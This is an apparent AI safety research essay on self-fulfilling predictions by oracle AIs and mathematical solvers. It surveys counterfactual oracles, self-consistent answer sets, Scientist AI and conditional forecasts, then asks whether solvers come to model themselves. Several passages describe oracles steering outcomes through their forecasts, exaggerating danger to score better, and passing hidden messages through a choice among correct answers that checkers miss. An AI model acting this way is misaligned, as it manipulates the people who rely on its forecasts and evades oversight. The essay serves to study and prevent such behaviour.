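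The tie-breaker might also be a goal. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare an oracle that maximises its expected score with one that reports its estimates truthfully. If announcing an 80% chance would make it 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%, the score-maximiser picks 80% because that outcome is easier to predict. The truthful reporter has no preference between them and will use some other tie-breaker, which its designers may not know. Rubi and Johannes worry about a capable system that favours predictable worlds, since the most predictable ones may be very bad for people. An oracle would need the right values to pick the answer that is best for humanity, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

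Correctness is also a weak standard for a single answer. If f(p) = p, every announcement is correct, but announcing 0.5 leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, while announcing 0 or 1 makes it certain. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can sometimes pass every reasonable test of calibration and still have the largest squared error of any forecaster in the comparison.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

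*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle*, which is meant to have only one correct answer. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, an event called an *erasure*. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

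Let F be the quantity the oracle has to predict, E the erasure and o the oracle's answer. Only erased answers earn a reward, so the oracle does best by announcing the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads an erased answer, so this value doesn't depend on o:

*E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o.*

The reaction function is therefore constant, and the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

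Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The correct published prediction for this company would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

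For the startup, the counterfactual oracle's answer is 0.4. If the investors take this as an ordinary forecast, the chance of success drops to about 0.31. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads it. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so she learns little from it about what will happen to her.

The objection holds for the founder but not for everyone who consults an oracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A health minister deciding whether to close schools needs to know what will happen without a warning. In the example where no ordinary forecast is correct, "An epidemic is certain if nobody hears this" is a correct and useful answer. Stuart Armstrong suggests another use in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming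 predictions* (2019), which is to compare the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure to measure how much its answer can influence the outcome.

Erasure also has practical problems. The oracle's answer is only as good as the test that follows an erasure, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody then tries the treatment. People who have lost an important answer will also want to ask again. If they ask a second oracle, the first can predict that they will read the second one's answer, and predictions can again influence the outcome. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles both predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people will read the other's. The only stable pair of predictions is then one that comes true when people read it, so the oracles have in effect searched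 for a fixed point together.

### Announcing a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence the founder, who consulted the oracle for that purpose. To take away the oracle's choice of answer, Heitzig has it announce a set C of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set.

To describe how people react to a set, let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The empty set amounts to no answer, and its f(C) is 0.4. Requiring only that f(C) belongs to C would still leave the oracle with a choice, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and neither contains the other. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is useless as an answer.

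Heitzig's condition is stricter. A founder who hears C might narrow it down to some smaller set and act on that. The set C is *strongly self-consistent* if it consists of exactly the probabilities that such readings can produce:

*C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.*

The oracle announces the smallest set that satisfies this condition, meaning the one contained in all the others. Such a set always exists, by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. The theorem requires only that enlarging C never removes anything from the right-hand side, which is true because a larger set has all the old subsets and some new ones. The reaction function doesn't have to be continuous.

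The oracle can build C from below, starting with the empty set. The reaction to the empty set is 0.4, so 0.4 has to be in C. The reaction to {0.4} is about 0.31, so 0.31 has to be in C too. The subsets of {0.4, 0.31} produce further values, and so on. In Heitzig's version of the example, the founder responds to the middle of the announced range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The resulting set consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points between that interval and 0.40. It contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9.

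Such an irregular set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. The smallest interval runs from the no-answer baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there, provided that f is continuous and never decreases as the announced probability rises, and that the reaction to a range never lies outside the reactions to its members. The pull towards 0.4 breaks the last condition, but a direct calculation for the startup still gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. If the oracle announces that interval, the startup succeeds with a probability of about 0.22, which lies inside it.

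In the epidemic example, suppose that people act on the midpoint of the announced set, and that the epidemic happens if there is no forecast. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is then {0, 1}, meaning that the epidemic is either certain or impossible, depending on how people read the announcement.

Removing the oracle's choice doesn't make the result neutral for the founder. The rule leads to the pessimistic end of the scale only because the baseline of 0.4 is below the tipping point of 0.8. Heitzig offers an alternative rule, under which the oracle announces an interval containing every correct single answer, here 0.10 to 0.90. This announcement leaves the chance of success at about 0.41 but tells the founder very little. The designers have to choose between the rules, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The oracle also needs good estimates of f for announcements it never makes,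 though it can learn only from the outcomes of those it does make.

### Leaving the choice to audited code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which has two components. The *Predictor* is a neural network that estimates probabilities. The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and selects what to release.

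The Predictor treats an announcement as an intervention. It answers questions of the form "How likely is success if the system is made to announce q?", and the answer can be different for each q. For the startup, the Predictor can report that announcing 0.1 leads to a 0.1 probability of success, that announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, and so on. It gives the whole reaction function without choosing which number to announce, so it doesn't have to find one that remains correct after publication.

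The Scaffold then looks for values of q that would still match the Predictor's estimate after their release. There may be several or none. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, which may include a lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If the designers count the startup's failure as the harm, the Scaffold announces 0.9. If no value is correct, the Scaffold can withhold the answer or release the value that comes closest. In the epidemic example, the closest value is 0.5, which is wrong by one half.

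Somebody still chooses the founder's future, but in code that other people can read. This works only if the Predictor doesn't bias its estimates towards one outcome. The training method, *consequence-invariant training*, is meant to prevent such bias. Nothing in it rewards or selects a Predictor because of what happens, or what somebody would like to happen, after its answers are released. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Its designers may add the results of its announcements to the data for a later training run, but they may not use those results to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

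Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand, without changing the past, should not affect the training or the ideal Predictor. They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the announced probability if that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in this range is correct, so a predictor with a goal could steer the counter towards +10 without error by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because if it pushes the counter one way at some position, it must push it equally the other way at the mirror-image position on the other side of zero. It could still steer the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

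Training without a reward for steering removes an obvious cause of steering, but other causes remain possible. The safety theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but this limit is low only if dangerous Predictors are rare among those with a similar training error and training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues support both assumptions with informal arguments but haven't established either for a specific system.

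Heitzig suggests using the smallest self-consistent set as the Scaffold's criterion. The designers would then not have to define harm, but Heitzig's rule produces a set, while the Scaffold releases a single answer.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecaster can often avoid the problem by predicting what will follow from each possible reaction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use an epidemic example very close to the one above. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. No single probability is correct, but this pair of statements is:

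- If officials don't impose distancing, there will be many cases.
- If they do, there will be few.

The officials' decision depends on the forecast, but both statements remain true whatever they decide.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if its conditions account for every path from the forecast to the outcome. For the startup, the oracle could state the chance of success for each combination of investment and working hours. If customers also read the forecast and change what they buy, the forecast needs a condition about customers too.

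A conditional forecast doesn't tell the founder her overall chance of success, because that depends on what she and her investors do next. This omission is often an advantage for someone about to make a decision. It also leaves the choice between the good and bad outcomes with the people involved.

The oracle may still have an incentive to give a false forecast. Suppose the number of cases is easy to predict with distancing and close to random without it. An oracle graded on what happens will score better if officials impose distancing, so it can gain by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this in general. They propose either linking the oracle's score to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, or grading only the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities, so that the oracle isn't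 penalized when the outcome is hard to predict.

### The same startup without readers

Program S has the same reaction function as the startup but no readers, so it separates the remedies that depend on influencing people from those that depend only on the mathematics.

Erasing the solver's printed answer doesn't help, because S computes the same answer for itself. The expected output of S given an erasure still varies with the solver's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's equation fails, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all earn full marks. To get a single answer, we would have to ask what S outputs if the solver's algorithm gives no answer. A solver that does answer would then have to suppose something mathematically impossible. When one of their readers suggested reasoning from such suppositions, Rubi and Johannes replied that this seemed comparable to replacing the oracle with a simpler system.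 We can easily do this for S by replacing its copy of the solver with a program that never answers, but the resulting output, 0.4, is that of a different program.

Heitzig's rule applies here unchanged. Suppose S accepts sets as answers and outputs f(C) when its copy answers C. If the solver answers with the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, S outputs about 0.22, so the answer is correct. The existence proof requires only that every possible answer has a definite reaction, whether from investors or from the last few lines of a program. The solver must still work out how S's output varies with the copy's answer and finish within its time limit.

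For Scientist AI, the result depends on what the system intervenes on. If it intervenes only on the announcement, S is unaffected, because the copy in S doesn't read announcements. The Predictor would then report the same output for S whatever the Scaffold announces, and would not represent that its own system's algorithm determines that output. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their causal models don't handle logical constraints natively. The remedy works again if the system intervenes on the algorithm's result everywhere the algorithm runs, as in functional decision theory. The Predictor can then supply the reaction function, and the Scaffold can choose 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 by its published rule. If S contains only the Predictor, the Scaffold has no choice to make. It can run the Predictor on the same question, apply f to the result, and report what S outputs.

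Consequence-invariant training doesn't specify which answer to prefer for S. The finished Predictor's code doesn't exist during training, so the training data can't contain S with that code and a recorded output. The Predictor has to generalise from other questions, and its choice between 0.1 and 0.9 could depend on incidental details of training. This matters less in an isolated domain than it does for the founder, because no startup succeeds or fails as a result. But a solver that can choose among three correct answers could use the choice to pass a message to another system, and a checker that tests only for correctness would accept any of the three.

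Conditional forecasts work best. The solver can answer that S outputs f(p) if its copy answers p, and 0.4 if its copy gives no answer in the required form. This is true whatever the solver does, and a prover can establish it by reading the end of S's code, without running the copy. The forecast must describe how that part of the code treats each possible input. An ordinary "if" sentence about the copy's actual answer is not enough because, as in the five-and-ten problem, "if the copy answers 0.9, S outputs 7" is true whenever the copy does not answer 0.9.

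## Does logical self-reference require a self-model?

A solver can correctly describe how program S treats each possible answer even if it has no premise that the program inside S is its own. There is still a plausible argument that a capable solver will end up with a self-model:

1. A capable solver will meet questions that refer to it.
2. To answer them well, it needs accurate beliefs about its own behaviour.
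3. Accurate beliefs about one's own behaviour amount to a self-model.
4. So causal isolation doesn't keep a capable solver ignorant of itself.

The argument works only if "self-model" means the same thing throughout. People who worry about the conclusion usually take it to mean self-location or strategic use of self-knowledge, but the third premise is most obviously true when it means self-description.

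Whether the first premise holds depends more on who chooses the questions than on how capable the solver is. The designers of Yudkowsky's provability oracle fix its theorems in advance, so they can leave out any that encode its program. A solver that accepts arbitrary questions about programs will probably get one about its own code eventually, if only because its users are curious. Even a weak solver can get such a question, and it doesn't need a self-model in any of the four senses to receive one.

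The second premise fails for many of these questions. A prover's beliefs about itself don't help it determine whether its own axioms are consistent, and a solver's beliefs about itself don't help it answer the question about program D in time. A solver also doesn't need such beliefs to predict a copy's answer to a simple sum.

Self-recognition does help with some questions. Suppose someone asks whether program 4,817 answers "yes" to a hard question Q, and program 4,817 is the solver's own code. A solver that doesn't recognise the code has to trace it, which takes two billion steps if the program runs for a billion and each step takes two to simulate. A solver that recognises it can work on Q directly and report the answer it reaches, in about half the time. The shortcut fails on program D, where Q is the question the solver is already trying to answer. It can also give the wrong result if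 the solver works less carefully on Q when Q is part of another question, because program 4,817 would then give a different answer.

Another reason to accept the second premise doesn't depend on questions about the solver. A solver has to decide how long to look for a proof before it tries something else, and a solver that chooses its own practice problems needs a record of what it can't yet do. Both tasks require estimates of its own abilities. These estimates are a useful self-description, but they can be about "the search" without representing it as program 4,817 or as a process on a particular computer. Chess engines budget their time this way.

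### Two gods and a trail of sugar

The third premise rests on a confusion between having beliefs about the thing one is and believing that one is that thing. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, separates the two by imagining a pair of gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and a fuller description of the world wouldn't help, because they already have a complete one. In Lewis's account, each god lacks a belief that ascribes a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

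Similarly, a solver that had proved every theorem about the programs in its archive could have a detailed account of what program 4,817 does on each input, but none of its theorems would state that program 4,817 is the one proving them, because that isn't a mathematical statement. Byrnes argues similarly in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. He compares this to David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

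Lewis's example shows that someone can have a complete description of themselves without recognizing that it describes them. A real solver might not remain as ignorant as Lewis's gods, who have no particular viewpoint. If one of them felt cold, he would have good evidence that he was the god on the coldest mountain. A real solver has something like a viewpoint, because its memory contains its own intermediate results and not those of other programs. Suppose it works out that program 4,817, given the present question, would first factor a certain number and then try induction. If its own records contain exactly those steps, it has evidence that it is running program 4,817 or something equivalent. It couldn't tell from the records whether it was running program 4,817 or a copy with renamed variables, but this wouldn't matter for mathematical questions, since both programs give the same answers.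 The inference requires a solver that can treat its records as evidence about a program, and designers can leave that ability out of a simple prover.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that he was that shopper. In his teaching handout *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Sider asks what changed in Perry's beliefs at that moment. Something must have changed, because he stopped following the trail, but he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't express the new belief either, since Perry could have believed that and kept following the trail if he had forgotten his own name.

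Some philosophers deny that the word "I" has any special role here. They think Perry failed to connect two descriptions of one person, just as someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote a book without believing that Samuel Clemens did. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are, in the sense he meant. On either view, the solver can have a detailed description of a program without connecting that program to itself.

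Perry's discovery led him to deal with the sack. An isolated solver has much less use for such a discovery because it can change only its output. If it recognizes itself in the problem, it might take the shortcut on Q or give up early on D. A logical inductor gets part of this benefit without anyone building in the connection, because traders that happen to make the connection earn money.

### The dispute over the dualist predictor

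Training might produce a solver that recognises itself even if its task doesn't require it. In October 2019, several AI safety researchers debated this possibility for the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine from a story by Abram Demski that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would by default treat itself as one more object. Its world model might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic with a good record, but giving the predictor what Maxwell called an "ego" would probably take special code. If the predictor needed to forecast its own next prediction, it might begin to simulate itself simulating itself. It would either continue forever or fall back on a rough model based on its record. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear explanation of how this could go wrong.

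Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models. If the training data contain so much information about the predictor that it has to model itself, it would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. A simpler system would use the machinery for both purposes, and Hubinger identified this sharing with Maxwell's "ego".

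Maxwell objected that the data usually contain nothing about the predictor. He compared Hubinger's argument to expecting a zip program to compress its own source code unusually well because it is already familiar with itself. Hubinger answered that the length of the model matters, not the length of the data. GPT-2, an early language model, has almost all of its prediction method in the trained weights and very little in human-written code, so both copies would be inside the model.

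Maxwell then agreed that the predictor might find itself unusually easy to model in some ways. But someone who assumes that two similar staplers work alike doesn't therefore believe they are the same stapler. Hubinger maintained that the preference for simple models would prevent the kind of dualism Maxwell described.

Hubinger gives a good reason to expect shared machinery. However, a predictor that reuses its own machinery to forecast the Predict-O-Matic could do the same for an identical machine in another building, so reuse doesn't let it identify which machine it is. Sharing machinery gives the predictor the practical benefit of self-recognition, as in the shortcut on Q, without self-location. The argument also depends on Hubinger's assumption about the data. A solver trained only on theorems unrelated to its code has no second copy to merge.

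### Training on data the predictor has influenced

Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to the training method. If designers train a predictor on a fixed set of situations and outcomes and then freeze it, its predictions can't affect the data used to score it. Finnveden agreed that this predictor would probably be dualist. If designers instead score the predictor on what happens after it makes real-world predictions, training favours models whose predictions come true, including any that search for fixed points. Maxwell replied that he had the first method in mind and that the second sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Finnveden thought designers could use the second method while believing they were training an ordinary predictor.

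A predictor can reach a fixed point even if it has no representation of its own influence. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, A and B. When the predictor announces A, A happens 99% of the time. When it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that the outcomes are independent draws with a fixed probability. It estimates this probability from experience and announces A or B at random with the estimated odds. If it announces B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. The predictor learns the higher figure and announces B more often, which raises the figure again. In the long run, it announces B practically every time.

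Demski added that no clear line separates a predictor that searches for fixed points from one that drifts into them. He described someone who often asks the predictor what they will do, then does it if they can. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictions improve, and the two settle into a pattern that neither searched for.

The training method matters for isolated problems too. If the designers train a solver on a fixed archive of programs and their recorded outputs, none of those outputs depends on what the solver answers during training. Now suppose that in each round they instead write a new version of program S around the current solver, run it, and reward the solver if its answer matches the output. Each version's output is still a fixed mathematical fact, but the solver's current algorithm determines which version the designers write. Training then favours answers that S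 confirms, such as 0.1 and 0.9, whether or not the solver represents the program inside S as itself.

### A third-person model that comes true

Maxwell awarded the prize to a commenter called Bunthut in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Bunthut's example needs only a rough model of the predictor in the third person.

Suppose the predictor believes that the metal box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on what the box tells you. The predictor therefore works out which answers would be self-fulfilling and which of those leads to the most paperclips. People who don't trust their digital records use more paper, so it answers with the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The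 predictor is the metal box, so its belief about the box comes true, even though it has no goal involving paperclips and has never represented the box as itself.

The same thing can happen in a causally isolated domain. Suppose a solver believes that program 4,817 always gives the largest correct answer, and someone asks what S outputs when the copy inside it is program 4,817. The solver concludes that the copy will answer 0.9 and that S will therefore output 0.9, so it answers 0.9. If program 4,817 is the solver's own code, the belief is true in this case. A solver that believed program 4,817 always gives the smallest correct answer would say 0.1, and would also be right. But a solver that believed program 4,817 always answers 0.4 would expect S to output about 0.31 and would give that answer, which is wrong and contradicts the belief. So self-description can be enough to select one of several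 correct answers, even if the solver doesn't recognize itself in the description and has no preference between the answers.

Removing the predictor's self-model wouldn't prevent all self-fulfilling predictions either. Predictors that respond to each other's forecasts, like the two oracles that predict semiconductor prices, may reach a fixed point together. Maxwell points out in a follow-up that this can happen even if neither predictor has any knowledge of itself. A single predictor might also reach a fixed point if it believes that some other forecaster is always right, because while drafting its account of the future, it keeps revising that forecaster's prediction and the resulting events until they agree.

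### Can anyone build a solver that doesn't recognise itself?

Byrnes wanted to design a predictor that doesn't recognize itself. One of his suggestions in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* was to label some variables as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, and perhaps to prove formally that the program never mixes them. A reader replied that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of an agent, but that nobody has any idea how to build one. Byrnes's three examples included a future descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm similar to the human neocortex. The reader thought both could easily become self-aware, the fact that humans are self-aware being a reason to expect it of the second. More generally, the reader argued that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it.

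This is a serious criticism of a predictor that learns from the internet. A programmer can label the variables in hand-written code, but a trained network's weights have no labels that separate facts about the world from facts about the network. Byrnes replaced the proposal with a broader one in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about that direction. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores both the causal and the logical effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

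A mathematical solver has much less general reason than the reader to learn that it affects the world. That knowledge doesn't help it decide whether 7919 is prime. It could help only with the unusual questions whose answers depend on the solver's algorithm, and designers can leave those out of the training data.

### Do language models predict themselves better than other models do?

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how much self-knowledge they gain from training. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025; first released in 2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of that same behaviour. A typical question gave a prompt and asked for the second character of the first model's response. Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

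Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on six datasets held out of training. If the first model relied only on its training examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
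|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so the result doesn't simply reflect one model's greater ability. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

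*Looking Inward* suggests that a model may predict the second character of its response by working out the response internally and then reading off that character. This method resembles the shortcut on Q and would explain why the models failed when the response was long, for example when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. The 2024 version of the paper also reports that the models had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers.

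A model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, so its answers should match its own behaviour best even without special access to that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raised this objection and tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The study compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences with its answers to questions about which sentences were grammatical. The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict.

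Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, so their result doesn't directly contradict Binder's. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey concludes from both studies that models predict themselves better than other models do, because each has access to the concepts it has learned. He adds that this doesn't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

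Later results are mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the researchers compared each model with an average of the others and, unlike Song and colleagues, didn't adjust for similarity, so the same objection applies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from models in other families, even stronger models.

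On the other side, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about themselves and about each other. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, on the tasks it examined, a simple linear classifier that reads only the input matched the model's own performance. A correct self-report on those tasks therefore needn't reflect any access to the model's internal state.

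Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested broader self-knowledge, such as how often a model would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. They used nine evaluations and twelve model configurations from six labs, and measured how well predicted rates correlated with actual ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlations were:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
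|---|---|
| The model's own estimate, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own estimate, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' estimates about themselves, from the exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models seem to have had a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge specific to themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. The leading models in the study were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

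Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some narrow predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so each model partly described how it had behaved before the training. They call this a fixed-point problem. A record stays accurate only if the model still behaves as the record describes after being trained on it.

Separating individual answers from general tendencies makes the positive and negative results easier to reconcile. A model can compute one short answer on the spot, but its rate of giving in to users depends on what it does in many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single calculation inside the model represents that rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

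These findings weaken the inference from capability to self-knowledge, because models can be very good at solving problems and still know little about themselves beyond what an outsider could supply. The same seems to hold when models judge whether their own answers are correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which predictors based on several models' past answers did about as well as those built for a particular model. None of these experiments gave a model its own code and asked it to prove something about that code, so they are only indirect evidence about the solvers in this argument.

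### What a solver could infer from its problems

A solver that starts without a self-model might work out what it is from the problems it receives. Suppose these problems include source code, bug reports and questions about making neural networks faster. A capable solver could infer that people build systems to answer such questions, and that its own inputs resemble theirs. If the problems also describe particular AI projects, it could look for the one that best fits its own abilities.

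Removing the clues is difficult. One reader of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked for a company that sold advertising insights. The company removed enough personal information from its data to export it legally from the EU, but later found it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people on average. Source code contains similar traces, such as comments, variable names and instructions for particular hardware.

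Pure mathematics offers far fewer clues. The theorems of PA are the same whatever computer proves them, so they don't imply where the solver is, or even that there is a physical world. Designers could train a prover only on statements that it generates from the axioms, much as some game-playing programs learn by playing against themselves. If they then gave it an archive that included its own program as a bare number, it might eventually recognise that program from its intermediate results. It would still have no evidence about which computer was running the program, or who had built it.

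The choice of problems can reveal more about the outside world than the theorems do. For example, a request to prove that 7919 is prime is evidence that somebody wanted to know. A long series of questions about factoring large numbers might reflect an interest in breaking codes, and a problem written in Lean follows conventions that people designed for computers. But to use these clues, the solver would have to consider the hypothesis that somebody outside mathematics is choosing its problems, and a solver with no information about people or machines has little reason to single out that hypothesis.

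A language model that solves mathematical problems is in a very different position. General models such as Claude learn from large amounts of human writing, which includes descriptions of language models, the companies that build them and the computers they run on. A model can therefore learn all this before anyone gives it a theorem to prove, and restricting its later questions to mathematics doesn't remove the information. Designers who want a solver with no basis for self-location have to control its training data as well as its questions. They can't easily check their success by asking the solver about itself, because it might answer with a description of AI systems in general.
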